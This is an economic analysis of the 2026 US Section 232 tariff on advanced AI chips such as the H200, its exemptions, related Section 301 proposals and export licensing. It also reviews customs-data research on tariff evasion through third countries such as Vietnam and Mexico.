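President Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026, and customs officers began collecting its 25% duty the next day. The duty applies to a product only if it falls in one of three customs categories for computers and their parts and is, or contains, a logic chip within certain ranges of speed and memory bandwidth. U.S. Customs and Border Protection gave importers the following limits in *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*.

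| Range | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Upper | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

A chip has to meet both limits in the same row. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, falls well within the lower range. The upper range is so narrow that it nearly describes a single product. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* gives the H200 and the MI325X as its two examples.

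Importers pay nothing on the H100, whose slower memory puts it outside the lower range, or on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which are too fast for both ranges. The ranges make more sense as a charge on the chips that Trump had agreed a month earlier to let into China, and White & Case's lawyers read them that way. A tariff meant to protect American chip plants would hardly tax one model and exempt the models before and after it.

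Importers of an H200 or MI325X can still avoid the duty by declaring one of seven uses in the United States.

| Use | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Data centres | More than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data |
| Repairs and replacements | Work done in the United States |
| Research and development | Any systematic study, or systematic use of knowledge to make useful products, services or methods |
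| Startups | An "emerging growth company" under securities law |
| Consumer electronics | Outside data centres; includes gaming, personal computers, workstations and cars |
| Civil industry | Outside data centres; includes factory robots and machinery |
| Public sector | None beyond the use itself |

The Commerce Secretary may add other uses that he thinks strengthen the American supply chain.

The data-centre exemption favours the largest builders. If an H200 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 100 megawatts would power some 67,000 of them. Smaller buyers need another exemption, and many could find one. The definition of research is broad enough to cover most laboratories, and an emerging growth company can have annual revenue of a little over $1 billion. But a large bank that bought 500 H200s to run trained models in its own small data centre would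 owe the full 25% unless it could present the work as research. Its site would fall far short of 100 megawatts, its revenue would be too high for an emerging growth company, and the exemptions for consumer and industrial uses exclude data centres.

Importers claim an exemption by entering its code on the customs form. White & Case's lawyers noted that the January instructions did not specify what evidence an importer needs, although customs officers require records of what happened to other goods whose duty depends on their use. An importer could declare that H200s are for an American data centre and then send them abroad, but would need an export licence or have to smuggle them out. Export licensing is therefore a second check on false declarations, and probably a stronger one than the customs form.

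### Imports in the first half of 2026

The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first six months of 2026, and importers paid little or none of the tariff on them, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25% duty on these imports would have come to $35.8 billion.

The data-centre exemption probably mattered less than Hsiao, who writes for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, suggests. Processing units include ordinary servers with no accelerators, and most of the AI servers that American companies were buying in 2026 would have held chips newer than the H200, which are outside the tariff's scope. Without the exemption, most of the $143.2 billion would still have entered untaxed. The exemption would become valuable if a later tariff covered all advanced chips.

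These imports are therefore weak evidence of how buyers of compute react to a tariff, since nearly all of the buyers paid none. The imports may also not reflect ordinary demand, because companies that feared a broader tariff had reason to order early, which would raise imports in 2026 and lower them afterwards. With most goods, economists can recognise such stockpiling by a rise in imports followed by a dip, but sales of AI chips are growing so fast that a modest rise would be hard to see.

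### The second phase

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had recommended acting in two phases. In the first, the narrow tariff would accompany trade negotiations. In the second, the government would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. In his proclamation in the Federal Register, Trump asked for a report on the negotiations by 14 April and another on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. Section 232 also lets a president take further measures if he has no agreement 180 days after choosing to negotiate, and that period ended on 13 July.

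No decision came over the summer. The Next Web reported on 27 August that the Commerce Department had not published the July report or any details of the promised relief for investors. Trump had only asked Lutnick to send him the report, not to publish it, so he may already have had it. On the same day Tom's Hardware summarised a Politico story in which eight unnamed sources described a plan to extend the duties to products built with chips, including laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers. Commerce officials had indicated privately that the January exemptions might not carry over, and they were also discussing a phase-in period. The sources warned that the plan could still change considerably.

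Lutnick has since said publicly that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming but that companies committing to manufacture in the United States would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

Trump went further in early December. Just after helping TSMC's chief executive break ground on an expansion of the company's Arizona plant, he warned that companies without American production could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, as Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. Assuming a taxed share of 62.4%, an elasticity of 1 and full pass-through, a 300% tariff on all imported data-centre hardware would almost triple the cost of a data centre and put its builder about 14 months behind. Compute would probably not face that rate, because TSMC fabricates the logic dies of most leading accelerators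 and would be the first company covered by an exemption for those that invest in American production.

Memory makers are in a weaker position. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana, but it plans to start mass production there only in the second half of 2029, after Trump's term ends in January of that year. Its subsidiary Solidigm has dropped plans for two flash-memory plants in New York worth about $45 billion. Lee reports that SK Hynix had expected sales from its Chinese plant in Dalian to help pay for them, but could not get American approval to ship more equipment there. Export officials' reluctance seems to have helped prevent the kind of investment that the tariff threats are meant to attract.

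An undecided tariff can affect how much compute a country builds. A developer who orders servers in late 2026 for delivery a year later cannot know whether they will cost 25% more. Some developers will rush to import, some will write the risk into their contracts, and some may build in Canada instead. No public data separate these responses yet, so the size and even the direction of the effect on construction are unclear.

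### What replaced the emergency tariffs

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs under the emergency law in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The chip tariff survived because it rests on a different statute, Section 232. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, predicted that the ruling might not constrain a president much, since other laws could justify most of the same tariffs.

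The administration has been rebuilding its emergency tariffs under Section 301. It already had tariffs over forced labour, and on 25 November the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed new ones on 14 economies that he accuses of maintaining too much manufacturing capacity. Together the two sets effectively replace the emergency tariffs, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. Hunton's lawyers consider Section 301 a more durable legal basis because it requires an investigation, public comment and a hearing.

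The table lists the proposed tariff rates for economies that make chips, memory or servers, or assemble electronics. The rates come from Hunton and from Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026).

| Economy | Emergency tariff | Proposed tariff (mostly a maximum) | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| South Korea | 15% | 15% | 25% |
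| Japan | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Malaysia | 19% | 18% | 25% |
| Thailand | 19% | 18% | 25% |
| Singapore | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Vietnam | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| China | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Where the alternative rate is higher, Greer would apply it if he judged the economy's existing commitments unsatisfactory. Singapore and Vietnam have no final trade agreement with the United States and could get the lower rate by reaching one.

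Servers, chips, storage, most chipmaking machines, smartphones and personal computers are exempt, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. Technology from China would be taxed at up to 10%. Some other data centre imports are not exempt, such as the lithium-ion batteries many operators use for backup power, and chipmakers would pay more for certain parts of their testing equipment. These are small expenses compared with the accelerators. If the government withdrew the exemption for servers, the differences in the table would matter a great deal, since the tariff on a server from Vietnam could be more than twice the tariff on one from Taiwan.

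None of this is in force. Greer is taking written comments until 5 January 2027, holds hearings from 25 January and must announce a decision by 11 March. Tariffs usually follow within 30 days, though he could take up to six months. He has also asked whether to lower the rates for goods that already pay a Section 232 duty, which could matter if the second phase of the chip tariff takes effect first.

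American officials left chips and servers almost entirely out of the emergency tariffs, the January proclamation and the November proposals. The exemptions are good evidence of what officials expect a tariff on compute to do, but weak evidence of what it would do. In the January proclamation, Trump justified them partly by the need to use imported chips to speed up American AI. Studies of taxed goods, such as steel and furniture, are therefore a biased guide to compute, because governments tend to tax goods whose buyers they think can bear it.

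The proposal for South Korea could affect compute in a different way. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion* reports that Greer's office argues South Korea is building more memory plants than the market needs and that its expansion for AI "contributes to a potential overcapacity crisis". Since chips are exempt, the tariff would fall on other Korean goods and would only indirectly press the Korean government to slow the expansion. If the government gave way, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory might reduce the world's supply of accelerators, which no American tariff on chips has done so far. However, buyers now want more memory than they can easily get, so Korean companies have a strong reason to keep building whatever Greer decides.

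### An export levy collected as an import tariff

The 25% tariff was designed for chips bound for China, the one large group of accelerators on which importers actually pay it. Collecting it depends on three rules. BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States, and still presumes that it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else, so Nvidia can't send H200s straight from Taiwan. All seven tariff exemptions are for use in the United States, so chips about to be re-exported can't qualify. Trump also ruled out drawback, the usual refund on re-exports, so the Treasury keeps the duty after the chips leave.

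Washington had tried a simpler arrangement in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 chips sold to China in return for export licences. The companies had designed these weaker chips to comply with earlier controls. The H20's TPP is 2,368, less than a sixth of the H200's. No statute provided for such a payment, and Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

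The arrangement was open to legal challenge. Article I of the US Constitution bars Congress from laying any tax or duty on articles exported from any state, and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In 1998 it unanimously struck down a federal harbour charge on exporters because the charge was based on the value of their cargo and did not match the services they received. A 15% share of sales would be hard to defend as a fee for processing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government to charge fees for licence applications.

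An import tariff avoids both problems on paper, since Congress may tax imports and has let the President do so under Section 232. A challenger could still argue that a duty owed almost entirely on goods leaving the country amounts to an export tax. The government could reply that the duty falls on the chips as they arrive, before they are re-exported, and that some American buyers owe it too, such as the bank with the small data centre. Courts may never have to decide the question, because the companies best placed to sue need licences from the same government.

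The two levies also differ in what they tax, so a 25% tariff does not necessarily raise more than a 15% share of revenue. The tariff is a percentage of a chip's declared value at the border, which could be well below the final sale price if Nvidia imports the chip before selling it to the final buyer. Suppose Nvidia declares a chip at $15,000 and sells it for $30,000. The tariff yields $3,750, or 12.5% of the sale price, while a 15% share of revenue would have yielded $4,500. The tariff raises more only if the declared value exceeds 60% of the final sale price.

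The proclamation's wording also seems to let companies ship some chips through the United States without paying the duty. The duty is due when an importer enters chips "for consumption", the legal step that releases goods into the American market. Companies can often hold goods in a foreign trade zone, which customs law treats as outside the tariff territory, and ship them abroad without taking that step. Trump made importers fix the tariff status of covered chips when they bring them into a zone, but they still owe the duty only on entry for consumption. BIS could close this gap by making payment of the duty a condition of each licence.

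### How many H200s reached China

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The figure covers all Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200. These sales made up 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. The tariff on them would have been $600 million if every chip was an H200 declared at its full selling price, but the actual amount was probably lower.

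The number of chips is less certain. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. The 600,000 estimate is hard to reconcile with the sales, because at $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 chips and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Some of the chips in Hong Kong may have been sold in other quarters or still belong to Nvidia or its distributors, or the estimate may be too high. It would also be surprisingly high under the licensing rule's 50% limit, since Nvidia could legally send 600,000 H200s only if it had shipped at least 1.2 million in the US.

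If the estimate is right, there were three times as many chips in storage as xAI's Colossus held in March 2025. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government restricts H200 imports because it wants those companies to use domestic processors.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The day before, the administration had tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and moved to limit sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export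 controls, so caution about American politics may explain the halt just as well as Chinese policy does.

H200 sales are weak evidence of how a levy affects the spread of compute. The 25% charge did not prevent $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter, so at least some buyers, or Nvidia itself, were willing to bear it. But sales also depended on American licences, Chinese import permission, the 50% limit and Nvidia's own decision, any of which could have mattered more than the price. The H100 would make a useful comparison, because it meets the performance limits for a case-by-case licence but importers owe no 25% duty on it. A noticeable shift in Chinese demand from the H200 to the H100 would suggest that the levy was affecting choices, though the H200's better memory would make the result less clear. Nvidia reports both chips in one figure, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

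### China's tariffs and its rule on origin

China answered the American tariffs of April 2025 with its own. Within about a week it raised its extra duty on all American goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125%, which would more than double the price of an American chip. After the two governments agreed a truce in May, China cut the duty to 10%.

A 125% duty on American chips was a problem for Chinese electronics companies, which depend on chips that American firms design. On 11 April, the day the government announced that rate, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare a chip's origin as the place where its wafer was processed, wherever the chip was packaged. Nvidia's and AMD's processors, which TSMC fabricates in Taiwan, therefore counted as Taiwanese and avoided the duty, while chips from the American plants of companies such as Texas Instruments and Intel were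 still taxed.

Under this rule, an H200 that stops in the United States for testing still counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China. The rule also discourages the move of chipmaking to the United States that Trump's threats are supposed to produce. If TSMC fabricated a die in Arizona and packaged it in Taiwan, Chinese officials would treat the finished chip as American and charge the extra duty. American customs officers, who have often looked to the place of assembly, might well treat the same chip as Taiwanese. A company that sells in both markets therefore has a reason to fabricate its chips for China somewhere other than Arizona.

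China soon made exceptions for American-made chips too. In late April 2025 importers found that customs officers were no longer charging the extra duty on some of them, and Chinese media listed eight exempt tariff codes. None covered memory chips, which were the easiest for Chinese buyers to get from South Korean or domestic suppliers instead. As in the United States, officials seem to have exempted the chips that their industries could least do without.

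The exceptions are temporary. Beijing promised under the trade framework of November 2025 to extend its tariff exclusions for American goods until 31 December 2026, according to The Tribune's *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9* (2026). Washington has extended its own exclusions for 178 categories of Chinese goods until 9 January 2027 while talks continue. The expiry of Beijing's exclusions matters little for accelerators as long as TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, because they owe China no retaliatory duty. Beijing has kept H200s out by withholding permission to import them, which buyers cannot get around by paying more.

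## Customs-data studies of tariffs avoided through third countries

Because governments have exempted most AI hardware from tariffs, evidence on how traders avoid tariffs has to come from other goods, such as washing machines, shoes and furniture. Economists study these goods by comparing customs records. A direct shipment appears in the records of both the exporting and importing countries. A shipment that stops in a third country can appear four times, and differences between the entries can suggest what happened on the way.

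### Diversion, relocation and transshipment in the records

Suppose the United States puts a 25% tariff on a Chinese product and none on the same product from Vietnam. American imports from China fall and imports from Vietnam rise, but American records alone can't show why. Buyers may have switched to Vietnamese firms that already made the product (trade diversion), a Chinese firm may have opened a factory in Vietnam (production relocation), or a trader may be sending finished Chinese goods through Vietnam (transshipment). Vietnam's records help to tell these apart.

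| Kind of leakage | What Vietnam buys from China | What Vietnam sells to the United States | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade diversion | Little change | More of the product | Vietnamese firms may sell less elsewhere |
| Production relocation | More parts and machinery | More of the product, often a year or more later | Chinese investment in Vietnam rises |
| Transshipment | More of the finished product | The same product, within weeks and at a similar price | Factory employment hardly changes |

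Customs codes make these patterns harder to see. Countries share the Harmonized System of classifying goods only down to six digits, and a single six-digit code covers both a $1,000 desktop computer without a screen and a $300,000 AI server. A factory that imports plain machines and fits accelerators into them may record the same code for its imports and exports, as would a warehouse that ships goods on unchanged.

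Only transshipment with a false origin is illegal, but the server reaches a data centre in every case, so the cost and speed of each route matter more to the spread of compute than the law does. A trader can change a label in days, while a firm needs a year or more to build a plant.

### When a detour pays

A trader who disguises a good's origin saves the difference between two tariffs and pays for the detour. It is profitable when:

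(*t*₁ − *t*₂) × *V* > *F* + *H* + *q* × *P*

Here *V* is the value of the good, *t*₁ the tariff on goods from its true origin and *t*₂ the tariff on goods from the third country. *F* is the extra freight, *H* the cost of handling and delay, *q* the chance of getting caught and *P* what the trader must then pay, including the duty.

If *t*₁ is 25% and *t*₂ is zero, the detour saves $75,000 on a $300,000 AI server. This requires a tariff that depends on origin, and the chip tariff of January 2026 does not depend on it. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100, a server with eight accelerators, gives a packaged weight of about 170 kilograms. TAC Index, a company that collects air cargo prices, has mostly reported rates of roughly $4 to $7 a kilogram for general cargo from Hong Kong to North America since 2023. At $7, an extra flight of that length would cost about $1,200 per server, and a short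 flight within Asia should cost less.

Handling costs are harder to estimate. An allowance of $3,500 for insurance, storage and new paperwork seems generous, but it is an assumption. The price of compute has been falling by about 24% a year, so a two-week delay takes about $3,200 off the server's value. The whole detour then costs about $8,000, or 2.7% of the server's price. Freight would have to cost around $400 a kilogram to cancel out the saving.

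The penalty is the only serious cost of sending goods through a third country to avoid a tariff. American law caps the civil penalty for customs fraud at the domestic value of the goods, and for negligence at twice the unpaid duty. A trader caught evading $75,000 in duty on goods worth $300,000 could owe the duty plus up to $300,000 in penalties for fraud, so the detour is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 18%. If officials treat the false origin as negligence, the threshold rises to 30%. If the third country faces a 15% tariff, the trader saves only $30,000 and the threshold for fraud falls to about 7%.

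These are the chances of detecting a single shipment. A trader who sends one server a week, with a 1% chance of detection each time, has a 41% chance of being caught within a year. Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, told reporters that once officials find that an importer has falsified origins, they can charge duty on roughly a year of past imports, according to AP's *Trump White House says it's losing $19B-$26B a year in revenue*.

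Some traders can ignore the penalty. Carrie Owens, a former enforcement official, explains in Rogelberg (2026), *‘If your tariff was 0%, there’s no need to commit fraud’*, that American law lets a foreign company act as the importer of record, and that customs officials have few ways to punish one with no assets in the United States. For a shell company that can vanish, *P* is close to zero and the detour is profitable at almost any chance of detection. An executive order of June 2026 restricts the customs bonds such companies can use and requires more documents from them. A large cloud company can't ignore the penalty, because it has billions of dollars of assets within reach of American courts.

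Nobody knows *q*. *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a White House report from Navarro's office, states that customs officers found discrepancies in 323,677 shipments in the 526 days after President Trump's second inauguration, up from 93,744 in the 526 days before. They assessed $25.8 billion on the later shipments, or about $80,000 each. But the discrepancies include errors of every kind, and either more cheating or more checking would raise the count.

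A firm that relocates production pays no penalty but has to build a plant. If a $50 million assembly plant had the same running costs as the old one, it would recover its cost after about 750 servers at a net saving of $67,000 each, or about 2,300 at $22,000 each. Large server makers could reach either number quickly, so they have little reason to cheat.

### The evasion gap

Economists can also look for tariff evasion in the difference between what one country says it sold and what the other says it bought:

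evasion gap = ln(reported exports) − ln(reported imports)

If Hong Kong reports exports of $100 million of a product to China and China reports imports of $74 million, the gap is about 0.3. Some gap is normal because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, and clerks on each side may choose different product codes. These differences matter little unless they vary with the tariff, so researchers check whether the gap is larger for goods with higher tariffs.

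Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004) introduced this test in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*. They compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product, and tested whether the gaps rose with China's combined tariff and value-added tax rate. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% larger. The gap was also smaller when closely related products had high taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. If the 3% relationship held at every tax rate *t* and true imports never changed, reported imports would be proportional to e^(−3*t*), and revenue would peak at a tax rate of about 33%.

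With the same coefficient, a 25% tariff on servers would remove 53% of their value from the import records. But Fisman and Wei studied Chinese customs in the late 1990s, and the coefficient differs considerably between places and goods. *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs* (Beata Javorcik and Gaia Narciso, 2008) compared German exports to ten Eastern European countries with the imports those countries reported. For each extra percentage point of tariff, the gap between the two was 0.4% larger for standardised goods and 1.7% larger for goods that vary in quality. The second figure is higher because officials find it hard to judge what such goods are worth. Servers vary widely, and an officer who opens the case may not know which accelerators are worth $30,000 each. At 1.7% per point, a 25% tariff would hide about a third of their value. The large cloud companies that buy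 most AI servers probably cheat much less than that.

The gap also captures false values and wrong codes, which don't require a third country. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Peter Moustakerski and Wei, 2008) examines trade through Hong Kong. The researchers measured how much of each product other countries sent to China through Hong Kong instead of directly. The share rose with the Chinese tariff, although goods owed the same duty by either route. They tested other explanations for using a middleman, such as lower transport costs and the sorting and marketing that Hong Kong's traders do, and concluded that those traders also sold expertise in evading tariffs. The study shows that a port can attract goods by making tariffs easier to evade, even without a legal saving, but it does not measure how much duty China lost.

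China reported exporting $112 billion more to the United States in 2025 than American officials recorded as imports from China, as Rogelberg notes. In *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate*, Hunter Clark (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American figures show imports from China falling by about $66 billion between 2017 and 2024, while Chinese figures show exports to the United States rising by about $91 billion.

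Not all of the gap between China's recorded exports to the United States and US recorded imports from China is due to fraud. Until 2025 the United States let in parcels from China worth up to $800 without duty, and its trade statistics largely missed them. The gap is also an unreliable measure of transshipment. If a Chinese exporter declares Vietnam as the destination and the American importer declares Vietnam as the origin, neither country's figures for trade with the other include the shipment, so it adds nothing to the gap.

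### Lawful rerouting since 2012

The clearest case of production relocation involves washing machines, because only a few firms make most of those sold in the United States. Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot (2020) studied it in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*. When the United States imposed anti-dumping duties on machines from South Korea in 2012, production moved to China. When it imposed duties on machines from China in 2016, production moved to Thailand and Vietnam. American prices fell or barely moved each time. But the price rose by almost 12% in 2018, when the United States taxed washers from nearly every country. The price of dryers, which were not subject to the tariff, rose by about as much because shops sell the two together.

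Servers come from a few contract manufacturers with plants in several countries, so a tariff on one of those countries would probably raise the cost of compute much less than the same tariff on all of them. When manufacturers have no untaxed country to move production to, prices can rise by more than the tariff. This happened with washing machines, where buyers paid more than the tariff once price increases on dryers and American brands are counted.

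The trade war that began in 2018 covered far more goods. *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?* by Caroline Freund, Aaditya Mattoo and colleagues (2024) uses the most detailed American import data. China's share of American imports fell from 22% to 16% between 2017 and 2022, and the authors attribute the decline to the tariffs. Large developing countries that were already good at making a product took China's place. Those countries also increased their imports from China faster than others, especially in strategic industries. This is consistent with factories moving there and using Chinese parts, but data on countries and products can't rule out that some of the imports were finished Chinese goods.

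*Global Supply Chains: The Looming "Great Reallocation"* (2023), by Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor, finds that Chinese firms invested more in Vietnam and Mexico, as they would if they were moving production there. Where China's share of American imports of a product fell by five percentage points, the unit value of imports from Vietnam rose by about 10% and that of imports from Mexico by about 3%. Buyers therefore paid something to avoid the tariff, though less than the tariff itself. The higher prices don't show whether the goods were made in these countries or only shipped through them, since a Vietnamese factory with higher costs and a trader taking a cut of the saved duty would both charge more.

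Exports to countries other than the United States are a better test of whether third countries are making more goods or relabelling Chinese ones. Pablo Fajgelbaum, Pinelopi Goldberg and colleagues (2024) found in *The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations* that many third countries increased their exports of the taxed products to the rest of the world, not only to the United States and China. Relabelling a Chinese good for sale in Germany does not avoid an American tariff, so this growth most likely came from real production. What countries had made before the war explained little of the wide variation in their export growth, which depended more on how their exporters responded to the tariffs.

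### Why estimates of illegal transshipment differ

*Exports in Disguise?*, by Ebehi Iyoha, Edmund Malesky and colleagues, uses records of individual shipments into and out of Vietnam to look directly for relabelled goods. They counted a good as rerouted if Vietnam imported it from China and exported the same product to the United States in the same quarter. By this measure, rerouting made up roughly 16% of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2021. The share was about 2% when they counted only products that the same firm had both imported and exported.

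Suppose a shop in Hanoi imports $10 million of Chinese phone chargers for local customers, while a Korean-owned factory near Ho Chi Minh City exports $10 million of its own. Matching imports to exports by country would count $10 million as rerouted, while matching by province or firm would count none. But matching by firm misses rerouting when one company imports the goods and its sister company exports them. The true amount of rerouting probably lies between the country-level and firm-level estimates, and careful researchers could defend quite different figures within that range.

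The White House lists five estimates of the value of goods rerouted to the United States and gives a sixth figure in its text. They range from $40 billion to $303 billion a year, or roughly 1% to 9% of American goods imports.

| Source | Billions of dollars a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 40 | Goods passing through a third country, from a model of 2023 trade |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 34 to 90 | Products that moved from China to a third country's exports after 2018 |
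| Commerce Department, by shipment | 67 | The same product arriving from China and leaving for the United States from one region in one quarter, in Mexico, India and Vietnam |
| Exiger | 51 to 100 | Shipments with matching codes, timing and value, plus an allowance for those not screened |
| Commerce Department, by product | 109 | The fall in imports from China where imports from elsewhere rose |
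| Altana | 303 | Goods passing from one factory to another before reaching the United States |

The Council of Economic Advisers took its method from a 2025 paper by Freund. Its economists look for products covered by the 2018 tariffs on China where China's share of American imports fell, a third country's share rose, and that country bought relatively more from China. They value this trade in two ways. If a country buys $100 million of such a product from China and sells the United States $80 million, of which $50 million reflects its share before the tariffs, the broad method counts $80 million and the narrow one $30 million.

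The Commerce Department's $109 billion is the fall in imports from China during 2025, so it includes legitimate diversion and relocation, as the White House acknowledges. Its $67 billion is the total for a whole year, and some of that trade may have existed for years. The White House presents the $67 billion as more than 60% of the $109 billion, but one is a yearly total and the other a change, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much of the change was illegal. The two figures are also easy to confuse. *The Great Transshipment Scam*, Navarro's article introducing his office's report, attributes the $67 billion to the method that produced the $109 billion.

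Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by transshipment. Navarro's example is a recliner made in a real furniture factory near Ho Chi Minh City, with thousands of workers, that contains a finished motor from China. He calls this illegal transshipment because the motor escapes 25 percentage points of tariff. Customs officers would ordinarily judge the recliner as a whole, which takes a good deal of work to sew and assemble. The White House concedes that some of the imports it objects to may comply with origin rules, and asks Congress to rewrite those rules. Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026) points out that the White House report does not change any tariff or rule of origin. Srivastava (2026), in *Why the White House’s China Transshipment Claims Look Like a Red Herring*, finds little evidence of widespread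 fraud in the report. He is a former Indian trade official, and India is on the White House's list.

The estimates of lost money are weaker still. The widely reported loss of $19 billion to $26 billion a year is an estimate of federal revenue lost through lower GDP, not of unpaid duty. The White House takes $75 billion of rerouted goods, assumes that each dollar lowers GDP by $1.50 to $2, and counts 17% of that as lost revenue. But a Chinese good with a Vietnamese label adds to the American trade deficit only if it would otherwise not have been imported or an American firm would have made it.

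To estimate unpaid duty, the White House assumes that rerouting saves 25, 35 or 45 percentage points, which gives $19 billion to $34 billion on the same goods. It puts the average tariff on Chinese goods near 50%, but the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which Rogelberg cites, put it at around 23% in August 2026. That lower figure is only about 10 points above the 12.5% tariff now charged on many Vietnamese goods, which implies about $8 billion in unpaid duty. The $8 billion estimate is probably too low, because traders have most reason to reroute the goods with the highest tariffs.

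### The American finding on Vietnam

In November the US Trade Representative accused 14 economies of excess capacity, and Vietnam faces the highest proposed tariff among them, at up to 35%. His findings on Vietnam also include encouraging transshipment from other non-market economies or failing to address it, according to The National Law Review (2026). Vietnam's trade ministry says the Americans list transshipment among the factors they think may contribute to overcapacity, along with industrial planning, land, labour conditions, credit, price controls and foreign investment, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ đề xuất thuế bổ sung tối đa 35%*.

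The two accusations are in tension. Relabelled goods use no Vietnamese factories, so the more of Vietnam's exports are relabelled Chinese goods, the smaller its own capacity must be. American officials could answer that Vietnam gives China's excess capacity an outlet, but that is a claim about policy. Estimating how many goods take this route would require evidence that the officials have not made public.

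The available evidence comes mostly from people with a stake in the matter. American customs officers inspected Chinese-linked factories in Vietnam in mid-2026, checking raw materials and how much value each plant added. Unnamed people quoted in *US probes China-linked factories in Vietnam, stoking new tariff fears* (Stevens and Nguyen) said the United States had not provided significant evidence of Chinese goods passing through illegally. Marc Knapper, the American ambassador until 2026, said that only a "very small percentage" of Vietnam's exports to the United States are illegally transshipped (Ganglani 2026, *Vietnam's $140 billion U.S. surplus isn't driven by illegal transshipment, says ex-ambassador*). He gave no number, but his judgment is close to the 2% that Iyoha and colleagues found when they matched firms. Based on the trade gap that Stevens and Nguyen cite, Vietnam sells the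 United States at least $178 billion of goods a year, so 2% would be at least $3.6 billion and 16% at least $28 billion.

The proposed tariff would not single out the goods at issue. It would apply to nearly all Vietnamese goods outside a list of exemptions covering 2,121 tariff codes. An earlier deal with Vietnam, announced in July 2025, set tariffs of 20% on ordinary goods and 40% on transshipped ones, but did not specify how officials would identify transshipped goods. The deal's status has been uncertain since the Supreme Court's ruling on the emergency tariffs.

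A high rate on every Vietnamese good would also make false labels less attractive. A Chinese product subject only to the proposed 20% would pay less than the same product from Vietnam at 35%, so relabelling it would bring no gain. A Chinese product that also pays an older 25% duty under Section 301 would still save about 10 points if labelled Vietnamese. These figures assume that the duties are simply added together, although Crowell & Moring's lawyers note that the American notices give no formula for combining them. If a trade agreement rewards Vietnam for cooperating on transshipment by cutting its rate to 20%, the saving on the second product would rise to 25 points, making transshipment more profitable.

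Under the proposal, honest producers would be the ones to leave. An industrial-park manager quoted in The Korea Times' *Vietnam seeks US trade deal as tariffs threaten clothing, footwear exports* (2026) said tariff uncertainty had pushed some production out of Vietnam even before the proposal. Footwear officials say Indonesia has attracted new investment while expansion in Vietnam has stalled. The threat of a tariff can apparently be enough to make firms relocate.

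### Computer servers from Mexico

Mexico is a good test of these methods because many AI servers for American data centres come from there. According to figures CCIA took from Census data, the United States imported 9% fewer processing units from Mexico in 2025 than in 2019, but their average value was three and a half times as high, so the total value of these imports roughly tripled. The change accelerated in 2026. Through August, units were down a further 24% from a year earlier while their total value more than doubled, so the average unit was worth more than 2.6 times as much.

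If many Chinese servers had been relabelled, the number of units should have risen, but it fell. This is evidence against large-scale rerouting but not proof, because the category also includes desktop computers and ordinary servers, and a drop in those could hide an increase in AI servers from any country.

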